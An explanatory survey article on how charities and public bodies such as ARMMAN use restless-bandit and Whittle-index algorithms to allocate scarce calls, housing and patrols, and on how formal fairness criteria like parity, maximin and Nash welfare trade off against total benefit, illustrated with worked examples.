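# What fairness means to health, conservation and housing organisations, and to the algorithms that allocate their resources

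## What are these systems, and why did fairness become a question for them?

Charities, health programmes, wildlife agencies and housing authorities can usually reach only a fraction of the people or places that could use their help, because a health worker can make only so many calls in a week and a ranger can walk only so far. Since the late 2000s, computer scientists have built algorithms for public bodies, and later for charities, that choose where the next patrol or call should go. These organisations have their own ideas of what is fair, while computer scientists define fairness with mathematical conditions, or formal criteria. One criterion might require that each group receive help at the same rate, and another that the worst-off group do as well as possible. What the organisations consider fair may not match these criteria, and in 2020 researchers in the field identified the relation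 between the two as an open question.

One such programme is run in India by ARMMAN, a maternal and child health charity that sends weekly recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22 per cent drop out within three months, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026). A live call from a health worker can bring a woman back, but ARMMAN has too few workers to call everyone. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports a seven-week study in 2021 that randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups. In one group of 7,668 women, an algorithm ranked everyone each week and ARMMAN's staff called those at the top, an average of about 225. After seven weeks they had reached about 20 per cent of the group, which is close to what ARMMAN can normally manage. Any rule for choosing whom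 to call would therefore have left out about four women in five, at least for the time being. The women who were not called still received the recorded messages and could request a call.

### Who is involved, and who sets the objective

In this case, ARMMAN is the partner organisation, meaning the charity, agency or public body that runs the programme and works with the researchers. Its callers are the front-line workers, and the women are the beneficiaries. The researchers, here from Google Research India and two universities, build the algorithm. A "stakeholder" is anyone with a stake in the allocation, including the communities around the beneficiaries.

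An algorithm of this kind needs an objective, a quantity to make as large as possible, and somebody has to choose it. On the usual account, the partner organisation does. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reviews twelve years of such projects and describes how they begin. In a stage it calls immersion, the researchers travel to the site and find out who makes the decisions, what information they have and what budget they work within, so that they can understand the problem as the decision-maker does.

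In *Public Health Calls for/with AI*, Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues (2023) describe roughly this division of labour in a similar call programme in Mumbai, based on fieldwork with organisations they did not name. The charity defined "engagement" as listening to at least one message a week for at least 30 seconds, and the technology company built a model to maximise it. The charity also chose to help through live calls. It had tried text messages first, but calls worked best, although they cost the most. The callers become involved after these decisions, when they receive a weekly list of names on a phone application. Beneficiaries had even less say in the 2021 study, in which Mate and colleagues collected no interviews or feedback from the women.

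Partner organisations' goals do not always prevail, however. For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who had worked for non-profits, international organisations or government services on 14 AI projects. The priorities of funders and technology teams often displaced the organisations' own goals. Many interviewees had expected a working product, but only two of the 14 projects reached deployment. The sample is small and covers only one side of each partnership, so it cannot show how common the problem is, but it does give a reason to check whose objective the algorithm serves in any particular case. The software did include some of ARMMAN's own rules. For instance, the charity wanted no woman to receive more than one of these calls within a set number of weeks, so the researchers added "sleeping states" for women who had just had one.

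### The restless bandit

The model behind ARMMAN's ranking is called a restless bandit, after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of machines and must decide which arms to pull. In the classical version, a machine that nobody plays stays as it was. *On an index policy for restless bandits* (Weber and Weiss, 1990) describes the restless version, in which each project, or machine, changes state over time whether or not it receives any effort. This version suits people better, because a woman who gets no call this week may drift away from the programme or start picking up the phone again of her own accord.

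In symbols, there are N women. Each is in a state s, which is 1 if she listened this week and 0 if she did not. For each woman the planner takes an action a, which is 1 for a call and 0 for no call. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that a woman in state s, after action a, will be in state s′ next week. Four numbers are enough to describe a woman: her chance of listening next week from each of the two states, with a call and without one. The budget allows at most K calls a week, so the actions must satisfy

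a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N ≤ K.

A week of listening earns a reward of 1 and a week of not listening earns 0. The planner multiplies rewards t weeks ahead by βᵗ, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1, and looks for the policy with the largest expected total. The total counts weeks of listening regardless of who listens.

ARMMAN had few records of past calls to any one woman from which to estimate the four numbers. Mate and colleagues therefore sorted 4,238 earlier beneficiaries into 40 clusters by how their listening changed when nobody called, and pooled the data within each cluster. They then assigned each new woman to a cluster using details she had given the health worker at registration, such as her age, education and income bracket. Her place in the ranking thus depends partly on how earlier women with similar details behaved.

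### The Whittle index

Computing the exact best policy is infeasible for a programme of this size. With 7,668 women, each in one of two states, the group as a whole can be in any of 2⁷⁶⁶⁸ states, and computer scientists don't expect a fast method to exist for the general problem. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed an alternative that scores each person separately, as if nobody else were competing for the call, and then gives the K calls to the people with the highest scores.

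The score is a price. Suppose that somebody pays the planner a subsidy λ for every week in which a given woman gets no call. With a small subsidy the planner still prefers to call her, and with a large one the planner would rather take the money. The Whittle index is the subsidy at which the two are worth the same:

W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q_λ(s, 0) ≥ Q_λ(s, 1).

Here Q_λ(s, a) is the total expected reward, subsidies included, from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards.

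This example uses three invented women, none of whom is listening now. To keep the sums short, we assume that a call has no effect on a woman who already listens, that a woman who listens this week has a 0.9 chance of listening next week, and that β is 0.9.

| | Chance of listening next week without a call | Chance with a call | Gain | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.29 |
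| Bina | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Chitra | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

If Asha listens in some week, that week counts as 1. Listening also raises her chance of listening the following week from 0.1 to 0.9, a difference of 0.8, which discounting reduces to 0.72. Each later week's effect is 0.72 times the previous week's, so getting her to listen again is worth 1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + …, or about 3.57 weeks of listening. A call adds 0.4 to the chance that she listens a week from now, so after discounting its value is 0.9 × 0.4 × 3.57, or about 1.29. The same steps give the other two figures. Bina's gain in the first week is four times Chitra's, but their indices are fairly close because Bina would often have started listening again without the call.

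Niño-Mora (2026), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, attributes the popularity of index rules of this kind to their intuitive appeal, ease of computation and often strong results in practice, and to proofs that under certain conditions they come close to the best possible policy as the problem gets larger. But they can also perform very badly. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) constructs examples, modelled on phone-based health programmes, in which the best policy earns at least (1 − ε)/(1 − γ) times as much as the Whittle ranking, where γ is the discount factor and ε is a constant that can be very small. With γ at 0.95, the ratio can approach 20. Although the examples are artificial, they are a reason not to assume that the Whittle ranking is efficient and that any concern for fairness must make it less so.

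### Why some people are never chosen

The planner can make one call a week. It goes to Asha if she is not listening, and to Bina if Asha is listening but Bina is not. Chitra gets a call only when both of the others are listening. In a population of thousands, with a few hundred calls, someone in Chitra's position may never get one.

*Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) describes a general problem with Whittle-based policies, which tend to give all the help to a small number of people and ignore most of the rest. In the paper's model, everyone would benefit from a call, but the method ranks people by how much they would benefit and doesn't guarantee anyone a chance above zero of getting one.

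Neglect can also lead to more neglect. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) describes how a beneficiary who gets no call may enter a bad state in which even a call would help little, so her score stays low and she continues to be passed over. In simulations for *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), almost half of the people never received help when the method had no fairness constraint, and the paper warns that the same can happen to whole regions or communities.

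The field data from India are milder, since seven weeks is too short to show that anyone would never get a call, but the calls were still concentrated in a few clusters. The algorithm drew all its names from four of the 40 clusters in the first week and from seven in the second. Every first-week call went to a woman who was not listening. A second group in the study got the same number of calls in order of enrolment, a method called round robin. Its calls went to 20 clusters, and 64 per cent of its first-week calls went to women who were not listening.

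ARMMAN had recommended calling women in order of enrolment for this comparison. According to Mate and colleagues, non-profits often work through their lists in a set order because staff can do it easily and it reaches a fair cross-section of people. At 225 calls a week, this round robin would call each of the 7,668 women once in about 34 weeks. But it kept fewer women listening than the algorithm did, so a charity that insists on turns gives up some of the good its calls could do.

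Front-line workers may care about this as much as beneficiaries do. Herlihy and colleagues cite evidence that many clinicians suffer distress when shortages force them to refuse a patient a treatment that would help, and that some then improvise. If an algorithm's results seem unethical to staff, they may set its list aside and serve beneficiaries in turn.

### Three principles of local justice

Whether Chitra has a complaint depends on what the organisation thinks its help is for, and institutions have long had to answer questions of that sort. Jon Elster studied how they do it in *Local Justice* (1992), using cases such as college admissions, organ transplants, layoffs and the military draft. The justice is "local" because each institution works out principles for the good it controls, and these need not carry over to other goods. Roth (1993), reviewing the book, noted Elster's emphasis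 that the subject had yielded no concise set of organising principles.

Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, brought Elster's work to computer scientists. Das objects that they have taken their objectives from economics, usually the sum of everyone's welfare and occasionally maximin (the welfare of the worst-off) or Nash welfare (the product of all the welfare levels). Real institutions often rank people in ways that match none of these. Many use lotteries, queues, quotas, age or influence, but Das concentrates instead on rules based on how well a person is doing, where data and prediction have most to offer. If a single number w represents a person's welfare, three such rules are in common use. The last column below applies them to Asha, Bina and Chitra, with w as the chance of listening next week.

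| Principle | Who comes first | An institution that uses it | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest need | Lowest w before help | Homelessness services in most of the United States | Chitra, Asha, Bina |
| Best final state | Highest w after help | Some selective public schools | Bina, Asha, Chitra |
| Greatest gain | Largest rise in w | Battlefield triage | Asha, Bina, Chitra |

If only one call is available, each principle picks a different woman. Ranking the women by greatest gain gives the same order as ranking them by Whittle index, because the index measures how much a call adds, including in later weeks. The two orders can differ in other cases, since a small gain that lasts can have a higher index than a larger one that fades. Even so, an organisation that adopts a Whittle ranking has in effect adopted the greatest-gain principle used in triage, whether or not anyone discussed it in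 those terms.

Das does not hold that any of the three principles is best everywhere. Greatest gain may be the right one for a call programme, but transplants show what can count against it. Organs from deceased donors commonly go to the sickest patients first, though operating on less sick patients earlier in their wait might produce better results overall. If the less sick had priority, people would feel that society could abandon them, and Das reports that this feeling itself counts as a harm.

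The principles also require different information. An organisation that ranks people by need must estimate how each person will fare without help. To rank them by gain, it must also estimate how the same person would fare with help, which is much harder if few people like her have ever received it. ARMMAN's researchers had no usable data on the effect of calls for a few of their clusters, so they had to fill the gaps with a rule of thumb. An error in those estimates can move a whole cluster of women up or down the list.

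Nobody observes w directly either. Elster (2012), in *Local justice and interpersonal comparisons*, observed that institutions sometimes compare candidates by their welfare but more often use proxies for it. Homelessness services in the United States, for example, have used a vulnerability score whose validity is in some doubt. Thirty seconds of listening is likewise a proxy for the health of a mother and her child.

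People who know an allocation rule may change their behaviour to benefit from it. Roth describes doctors who put unborn children on the transplant waiting list because time on the list earned priority, until the authorities revised the rules. Das mentions reports from Los Angeles of people giving false answers to raise their scores for homelessness services. A larger worry is that a series of decisions, each fair by the standards of the institution that makes it, can together cause serious trouble for one group, and no single institution is in a position to notice.

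### The question of 2020

The projects that Perrault and colleagues reviewed began with police patrols at Los Angeles airport in 2007 and moved on to conservation and public health. Resources were very scarce in all of them. At one point, 60 rangers were patrolling the almost 4,000 square kilometres of Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda. The researchers generally measured success by a total or a rate, such as the share of homeless young people who had received a message about HIV prevention.

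Work like this raises questions of fairness. For tuberculosis patients in Mumbai, the team trained a model to be most accurate about the patients who could benefit from a health worker's attention, whereas the standard approach aims to be equally accurate about everyone. Successful interventions rose by about 15 per cent, although the model became worse at predicting who would take their medicine. A health programme might well accept that trade-off, but it might also want to know which patients the predictions had become less accurate for.

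The article discusses fairness in one paragraph near its end, calling it "an emerging concern". The researchers wrote that fairness had previously been "a part of the ethos of partner organizations", but questions about it had begun to come up in the research as those organisations learned more about bias in AI systems. One plausible reading is that fairness had depended on working habits, such as going down a list in order so that everyone gets a turn. When a ranking replaces the list, that habit is lost unless someone writes it into the objective.

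The team was already exploring algorithmic solutions and cited two papers from 2019, one about fairness between groups when information spreads through a social network. A key question they left for the future was "the interaction between domain-specific stakeholder perspectives on fairness and algorithmic approaches".

An algorithm that does whatever stakeholders think fair may reproduce their biases. Das recalls the Seattle committee that decided in the 1960s who would have access to dialysis, and relied heavily on judgements of social worth that reflected its members' own values and biases. It is also not obvious what stakeholders think is fair. Perrault and colleagues did not explain in that paragraph what any of their partners meant by fairness, and there is no reason to expect a tuberculosis clinic, a national park and a shelter for homeless teenagers to mean the same thing.

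## Which formal criteria apply when help is scarce, and can they all be met?

Computer scientists have proposed at least half a dozen formal criteria for sharing out scarce help fairly. These differ mainly in whether they equalise the help itself, the chance of getting it, or how people fare afterwards.

An invented housing programme shows how much the choice of criterion matters. Two groups, A and B, each contain 100 homeless people, and the housing authority has 100 homes. Without one of these homes, 40 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B will be out of homelessness two years later. With one, 70 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B will be. A home therefore raises a person's chances by 30 percentage points in A and by 40 in B.

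| Rule | Homes to A | Homes to B | Exits in A | Exits in B | Total exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 55 | 40 | 95 |
| Equal outcomes | about 29 | about 71 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 97.1 |
| Highest total | 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The equal split has the lowest total of the three. People in B start worse off and gain more from a home, so moving homes from A to B both narrows the gap and raises the total until B has about 71 homes. After that, raising the total further widens the gap.

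### Why error rates are a poor guide

Much of the research on algorithmic fairness concerns decisions such as lending and bail, in which an algorithm predicts a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend. The usual criteria compare the algorithm's errors across groups. Under "equalised odds", a lender must approve the same share of each group's applicants who would repay, and reject the same share of each group's applicants who would not. "Equality of opportunity" requires only the first of these.

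Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, object that such criteria implicitly count getting help as worth one and not getting it as worth zero for everybody. In the homelessness records they studied, help varied much more than that. A household might get a shelter bed for a month or two, a rented home for six months, or up to two years of transitional housing with intensive support, and households differed in which of these helped them most.

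Scarcity also makes error rates less informative. A lender with enough money can approve every borrower who will repay, so turning one down is a mistake. But ARMMAN would have had to leave most women without a call even if every prediction had been right. Help is also meant to change outcomes, and a housing authority can't observe how the same person would fare both with a home and without one.

### Equal help, equal help for equal need, and equal results

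Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, adapted several machine-learning criteria to services such as housing. Let H be 1 if a person receives a home, and Y be 1 if she is later out of homelessness. Allocation parity holds when both groups receive homes at the same rate:

P(H = 1 | A) = P(H = 1 | B).

The equal split meets this criterion. An authority can check this from its own records, without estimating how much a home would benefit anyone. But the criterion doesn't restrict who within each group gets a home, so a policy could satisfy it by housing the least vulnerable half of each group.

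Parity conditional on need deals with that problem. If L is a person's level of need, such as a vulnerability score, then people at the same level must have the same chance whichever group they belong to:

P(H = 1 | A, L = ℓ) = P(H = 1 | B, L = ℓ) for every level ℓ.

Suppose half of the 200 people in the invented programme have high need, with a 10 per cent chance of getting out of homelessness unaided, and half have low need, with a 50 per cent chance. If 25 of the high-need people belong to A and 75 to B, the group averages are 40 and 20 per cent, as before. An authority that houses everyone with high need satisfies the conditional criterion, because need alone decides who gets a home. But B gets three times as many homes as A, so allocation parity is far from met.

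Outcome parity concerns where people end up:

P(Y = 1 | A) = P(Y = 1 | B).

The number of homes each group receives now matters only as a means to an end. Jo and colleagues argue against making this criterion conditional on need. If Black people more often have high risk scores, applying it only among people with equal scores can leave the overall gap between Black and white people in place.

Recommendations can also satisfy parity when the resulting allocations do not, because people do not always receive what an authority recommends. Caseworkers in Los Angeles have described recommending homes for Black clients whom no landlord would then accept. Jo and colleagues therefore define separate criteria for recommendations and for the homes people get.

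### A minimum chance for each person

These parities compare group averages, so they offer little to someone like Chitra, who might never receive a call under the Whittle ranking. A minimum-chance guarantee applies to her individually. In ProbFair, the method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, each person i has a fixed probability pᵢ of getting help at every step, with

ℓ ≤ pᵢ ≤ u and p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N = k.

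Here k is the number of people the programme can help at each step, and the planner sets the limits ℓ and u. The lower limit ℓ must be above zero and cannot exceed k/N, each person's chance in a simple lottery.

The planner then wants the probabilities that do the most good within these limits. In the long run, a woman whom the programme calls with probability p listens in a share of weeks equal to

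f(p) = q₀ / (1 − q₁ + q₀),

where q₀ is her chance of listening next week if she is not listening now, and q₁ her chance if she is. Both are averages over weeks with and without a call, so they depend on p. ProbFair approximately maximises the sum of these shares over all the women, and each week it draws exactly k names in keeping with the probabilities.

With one call a week and ℓ at 0.1, ProbFair gives Asha about 65 per cent of the calls, Chitra 25 per cent and Bina 10 per cent. Bina comes last, despite having a higher Whittle index than Chitra, because ProbFair sets its probabilities in advance, without regard to who is listening in a given week. Bina listens most weeks anyway, so a call at a random time would usually make no difference to her.

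Herlihy and colleagues simulated 100 people over 180 steps, with 20 interventions per step. On a scale where no help scores 0 and the Whittle policy scores 100, ProbFair scored about 89 when everyone could expect at least 10 interventions and about 81 when the minimum was 18. Helping people in a fixed order scored 57. ProbFair scored 97 with no guarantee, so only a small part of the loss comes from ignoring people's current state. In a model of patients with sleep apnoea who use a breathing machine at night, ProbFair scored about 80 on average.

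People can still be unlucky with a probability of this kind. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of help each week has about a 12 per cent chance of getting none in 20 weeks. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* instead requires that each person receive help at least η times in any period of length L. The programme follows the Whittle ranking until someone is about to fall short of this minimum, and then gives that person the last available place. The paper proves that this policy is optimal under certain conditions on how people's states change. The same rule can also protect a region or community as a whole.

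However, deadlines can use up most of a small budget. In ARMMAN's 2021 study, guaranteeing each woman one call every 50 weeks would have taken about 153 of the 225 weekly calls.

Other methods tie a person's chance of help to how much she would benefit. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* requires only that the planner never be more likely to choose one option than another that would do more good in the long run. Everyone keeps some chance, but it can be tiny. Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024), in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, make the chance proportional to merit, which depends on the difference between a person's long-run results with constant help and with none. If merit equals that difference, Asha gets about 63 per cent of the calls, Chitra 31 per cent and Bina 6 per cent. Their theoretical results cover only programmes that help one person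 at a time. With several places to fill, proportionality could require a probability above one for somebody who benefits far more than everyone else.

### Maximin and Nash welfare

A guaranteed share of attention may not lead to balanced results. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the case that motivated it, a digital diabetes programme that can send out only a few expensive blood-sugar monitors each month. In its example, one group of patients responds quickly to the monitors, and another needs them for about twice as long to reach a healthy state. A third group avoids technology but is motivated enough to improve without it. A policy that maximises the total benefit sends the monitors to the quick responders, while an equal allocation wastes some on people who would improve anyway.

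Killian and colleagues therefore judge an allocation by the groups' outcomes. If V_g is the outcome of group g, the two objectives they consider are

maximin: maximise the smallest of V₁, V₂, …

Nash welfare: maximise V₁ × V₂ × …

Maximin makes the groups equal only where that helps the worst-off group. Nash welfare gives the same value to equal proportional gains, so doubling one group's outcome counts for as much as doubling another's.

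In one worked example, two groups share two units of help. Receiving b units gives group 1 an outcome of 2b + 1 and group 2 an outcome of 4(b + 1).

| Units to group 1 | Units to group 2 | Outcomes | Smallest | Product | Total | Best under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | (5, 4) | 4 | 20 | 9 | Maximin |
| 1 | 1 | (3, 8) | 3 | 24 | 11 | Nash welfare |
| 0 | 2 | (1, 12) | 1 | 12 | 13 | Highest total |

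Maximin gives both units to group 1, although each would do twice as much good in group 2. Killian and colleagues point out that if one group starts very low and hardly responds to help, maximin can spend the whole budget on that group, lose almost all the good the budget could have done elsewhere, and still leave the groups very unequal.

In the housing example, maximin gives the same answer as outcome parity. Nash welfare gives A only about 8 homes and produces about 99 exits in total. About 42 per cent of A and 57 per cent of B leave homelessness, so A starts ahead but finishes well behind. An organisation that adopts Nash welfare as a compromise between the highest total and equality may be surprised that the result is so close to the highest total.

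### Sharing a budget between groups

The algorithms that Killian and colleagues built for these objectives allocate the budget one unit at a time. For maximin, each unit goes to the group with the lowest average outcome, a procedure called water-filling. The groups in the worked example start at (1, 4), so the first unit goes to group 1 and raises its outcome to 3. That is still the lower of the two, so group 1 gets the second unit as well. For Nash welfare, each unit goes to the group whose outcome it would increase by the largest factor. The first unit goes to group 1 because it would triple that group's outcome but only double group 2's. The second goes to group 2 because it would double that group's outcome from 4 to 8, while group 1's would rise only from 3 to 5.

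Within each group, the people with the highest Whittle indices get the help. V_g is hard to estimate because it depends on every member's transition probabilities and on how well the programme uses its budget in later weeks. Calculating it exactly is infeasible, so the algorithms use an upper bound. Killian and colleagues prove that, for people who all respond alike, the bound exceeds the true value by less than (N − b)H, where N is the number of people, b the interventions per step and H the number of steps. For 300 people, 75 interventions and 20 steps, that margin is 4,500 out of a largest possible total of 6,000, so the case for the method rests mainly on simulation.

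Nash welfare also favours small groups. Suppose that a group of 10 people has 5 good outcomes and a group of 90 has 45, and that a call adds 0.2 in either group. The call raises the small group's total by 4 per cent and the large group's by about 0.4 per cent, so Nash welfare favours calling the small group, although its members are no worse off. Dividing each total by the size of the group changes neither percentage.

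Killian and colleagues correct this by copying members of the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. They find the best budgets for these enlarged groups, then scale the budgets back in proportion to the original sizes. This relies on the conjecture that a group twice as large, with twice the budget, achieves about twice as much, which their experiments supported. For one-off allocations, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, have a simpler remedy. Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, and they weight each group's logarithm by the group's share of the population, so that a call in the small group counts for as much as a call in the large one.

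Killian and colleagues compared these methods with the ordinary Whittle policy in simulations, using the Gini index of the groups' average outcomes, which is 0 when all groups do equally well. One test had 100 simulated people in five groups, two of which barely responded to help. With 20 interventions per step, maximin produced outcomes about 20 times as balanced as the Whittle policy, and corrected Nash welfare about 10 times, with almost no loss in the total. With 33 interventions, maximin gave many of them to the two unresponsive groups, which reduced the total. Corrected Nash welfare avoided this, but uncorrected Nash welfare gave far too much to a group of five people. In a model of a maternal health programme, the equitable policies lost at most 15 per cent of the total and were two to four times as balanced.

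For diabetes care, Killian and colleagues built a model from public data on blood sugar and on dropout from a prevention programme. It simulated 300 patients in six groups by age and sex. Whether the objective was blood sugar alone or blood sugar and engagement weighted equally, the equitable policies achieved practically the same total as the Whittle policy. Maximin made the groups' outcomes 1.5 times as balanced under one objective and 2.5 times under the other. These results are encouraging evidence that equity need not reduce total health benefits, but no real patient took part, and the planner knew every transition probability in advance.

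The method also protects only the groups that someone has defined. Sood and colleagues note that help may still be unevenly spread within a group, so Chitra could remain at the bottom of her own group's list. These problems arise because people respond differently. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues study an objective that accounts for how rewards are distributed as well as their total. They prove that if everyone's state changes in the same way, the best policy under this objective maximises the ordinary total and ignores people's identities. Whittle rankings can then be used both to raise the total and to distribute rewards fairly.

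### Equal help and equal results rarely coincide

Many authorities would like to treat groups equally and also see them do equally well. Jo and colleagues worked out when this is possible. Let s be the share of people who get help, β_A and β_B the groups' success rates without help, and τ_A and τ_B the average amounts by which help raises them. A policy achieves both allocation parity and outcome parity if and only if

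(τ_B − τ_A) × s = β_A − β_B.

In the housing example, the left side is (0.40 − 0.30) × 0.5 = 0.05 and the right side is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, so no policy achieves both. More homes would not be enough, because even with a home for all 200 people, 70 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B would leave homelessness. Both can be achieved only if the group that starts behind benefits more from help, by exactly enough to make the two sides equal. The authority controls neither where the groups start nor how much they benefit.

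The formula uses each group's average benefit, so it fits cases where the people who get homes benefit as much, on average, as the rest of their group would. If the authority could identify the people in B who would gain most from a home, it could narrow the gap further while still giving each group 50 homes. Jo and colleagues also assume that the authority can change only who gets help, not the help itself. Better support after people move in might achieve what reallocation cannot. The conflict has arisen in Los Angeles, where a committee of the homelessness authority reported in 2018 that housing reached Black and white people at equal rates, but that Black people returned to homelessness more often.

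Basing the allocation on need does not generally remove the conflict, even if the score predicts equally well for both groups. Let h_ℓ be the chance of a home for people at need level ℓ. Parity conditional on need and outcome parity hold together if and only if

Σ_ℓ h_ℓ × [τ_(ℓ,A) P(ℓ | A) − τ_(ℓ,B) P(ℓ | B)] = β_B − β_A.

When the authority in the example houses everyone with high need, the left side is 0.075 − 0.300 = −0.225 and the right side is −0.20. This policy comes close to parity, with 47.5 exits in A and 50 in B. The authority could make the two group averages match exactly, but only by passing over about 7 of the 100 high-need people and housing 7 low-need people instead. When the initial gap is wide enough, no set of chances can achieve parity.

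Jo and colleagues prove that for any policy based on need alone, there is one based on need and expected benefit that leaves the groups' outcomes at least as close together. Adding other personal details can narrow the gap further, and using group membership can narrow it most. But an authority that targets benefit no longer puts the most vulnerable first.

Their most hopeful result is that some policy that uses group membership can make all the groups' outcomes equal (outcome parity) if helping everyone in each worse-off group would raise that group's success rate at least to the level the best-off group reaches unaided. B meets this condition easily, since it is 20 points behind and could gain 40. But the condition does not include the budget. With only 30 homes, all of them for B, 32 per cent of B would leave homelessness, against 40 per cent of A with no homes at all. Many sensitive services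 also operate under rules that forbid the use of characteristics such as race, so they could not use such a policy.

### The same allocation can favour either group

People who agree to compare how much each group benefits still have to decide what to compare that benefit with. Mashiat and colleagues consider four measures. For each person, u is the chance of a good outcome with the service she receives, u_min is her chance with the service that helps her least, and u_max is her chance with the one that helps her most. In the housing example, u_min is her chance without a home and u_max is her chance with one. The table applies the four measures to the equal split.

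| Measure | Formula | Average in A | Average in B | Group it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | u − u_min | 15 points | 20 points | B |
| Gain | u / u_min | 1.38 | 2.00 | B |
| Regret | u_max − u | 15 points | 20 points | A |
| Shortfall | u / u_max | 0.79 | 0.67 | A |

With the 100 homes allocated this way, B has gained more than A compared with no homes, but has also missed out on more compared with a home for everyone. The authority would have to give A about 57 of the homes to equalise improvement, but about 43 to equalise regret.

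Mashiat and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. For any allocation, the difference between the groups in improvement and the difference in regret add up to a fixed amount:

(improvement_B − improvement_A) + (regret_B − regret_A) = Δ_B − Δ_A,

where Δ is a group's average distance between u_min and u_max. In the example, 5 + 5 = 10 points. Both differences can therefore be zero only if Δ is the same in both groups. If it is not, and if some policies favour one group on improvement while others favour the other group, then there is always an allocation that improvement and regret judge in opposite ways.

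For the ratio measures, the proofs cover only simplified cases with two types of people. In these cases, gain and shortfall can both be equal across groups only if the two types are equally common in each group. Improvement and gain are measured from the same baseline, but they also conflict unless people with low and high starting points are equally common in both groups, or the policy gives everyone the service that helps them least.

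Mashiat and colleagues then examined records of 3,375 households that received homelessness services in one metropolitan area between 2007 and 2014, together with a model's estimates of how each household would have fared with each service. The best service improved on the worst by an average of 7 points for households without children and 4 points for households with them. As the theorem suggests, the actual allocation favoured one of these groups when measured by improvement and the other when measured by regret. Caseworkers had made that allocation, so the ambiguity also arises without algorithms. Choosing a baseline, much like choosing between principles of local justice, means deciding what the service is for.

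When individuals start from different positions, a fair allocation between them may not exist. An allocation is usually called "envy-free up to one item" if nobody would prefer another person's share to her own once one item is removed from that other share. Such an allocation always exists if starting positions are ignored, and people can reach it by taking turns to choose. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (Boehmer and Kreisel, 2026) finds that it may no longer exist when each person's starting position is added to her share. In the paper's example, one person starts at 1 and values each of four identical items at 3, while another starts at 10 and values each item at 10. The worse-off person needs at least three items to meet the standard. The better-off person then gets at most one, which brings her total to no more than 20, but she values the other person's total at 21 or more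 even after one item is removed.

Boehmer and Kreisel follow this result with a weaker criterion that a programme can always satisfy. At first, only the people with the lowest starting positions take turns choosing. Others join once everyone already choosing has caught up with them. An organisation could explain this procedure to its beneficiaries without mathematics, but it would need to be able to compare their starting positions.

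### The price of fairness

Most of these criteria lower the total in some circumstances, and researchers call the loss the price of fairness. If T is the highest possible total and F is the total under a fairness criterion, the price is

(T − F) / T.

In the housing example it is 5 per cent for allocation parity, about 3 per cent for outcome parity and less than 1 per cent for Nash welfare. Some researchers use the ratio T/F or the plain difference T − F instead.

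The loss from maximin is much larger in the worst cases. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) cites an earlier bound under which the loss can approach 100 per cent of the highest possible total utility as the number of people grows. But such cases may be rare, and the same paper cites a construction in which a maximin allocation comes close to the highest total, under restrictive assumptions about randomly drawn utilities.

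Bachmat and Livni Navon found that fairness criteria can also greatly reduce the benefit from scarce resources for a more ordinary reason, which is that organisations often know more about some groups than others. For example, a clinic might have 100 specialist appointments for two groups of 1,000 people, each including 100 who have a disease. In one group, the clinic can use good medical records to pick out 100 people, half of whom are ill. In the other, it has no useful records, so any 100 people it picks will include about 10 who are ill. Giving every appointment to the well-documented group finds 50 cases. Equality of opportunity requires finding the same share of ill people in both groups, so the clinic must give about 83 appointments to the other group, and it finds only about 17 cases in all. Maximin has the same result here because the disease is equally common in both groups.

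The loss grows as the disease becomes rarer. With 100 ill people in each group of 10,000, about 98 appointments would go to the poorly documented group, and the clinic would find about two cases. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the ratio T/F has no upper limit in such settings. When gaps in information are large, a criterion designed to make up for them can thus waste nearly all of a scarce resource.

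They also propose two ways to limit the damage. Their version of Nash welfare, weighted by group size, always keeps at least half of the highest total when there are two groups of equal size, apart from a small allowance for errors in the predictions. They explain this by rewriting the objective as

log(total) − D,

where D measures how far the groups' shares of the total are from their shares of the population. The formula penalises imbalance, but the first term prevents the total from collapsing. In the clinic with 1,000 people in each group, this objective splits the appointments equally and finds 30 cases.

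Their other proposal, "achievable" equal opportunity, compares the cases found in each group with the number the clinic could have found by spending its whole budget on that group. With m groups, it finds at least 1/m of the highest possible total. In this example it also finds 30 cases, 25 of the 50 the clinic could have found in one group and 5 of the 10 in the other. Under both remedies, a group with poor records still gets less out of the service, so better records may help it more than a better formula.

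A larger budget can reduce the loss that fairness imposes on total benefit, but this depends on the criterion. *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (Sharma and Meshram, 2026) modifies the Whittle index to guarantee each group a long-run rate of completed jobs. In its numerical examples, fairness and profit conflicted less as capacity grew. In the five-group test by Killian and colleagues, however, the loss from using maximin grew with the budget, because more help went to people who hardly responded to it.

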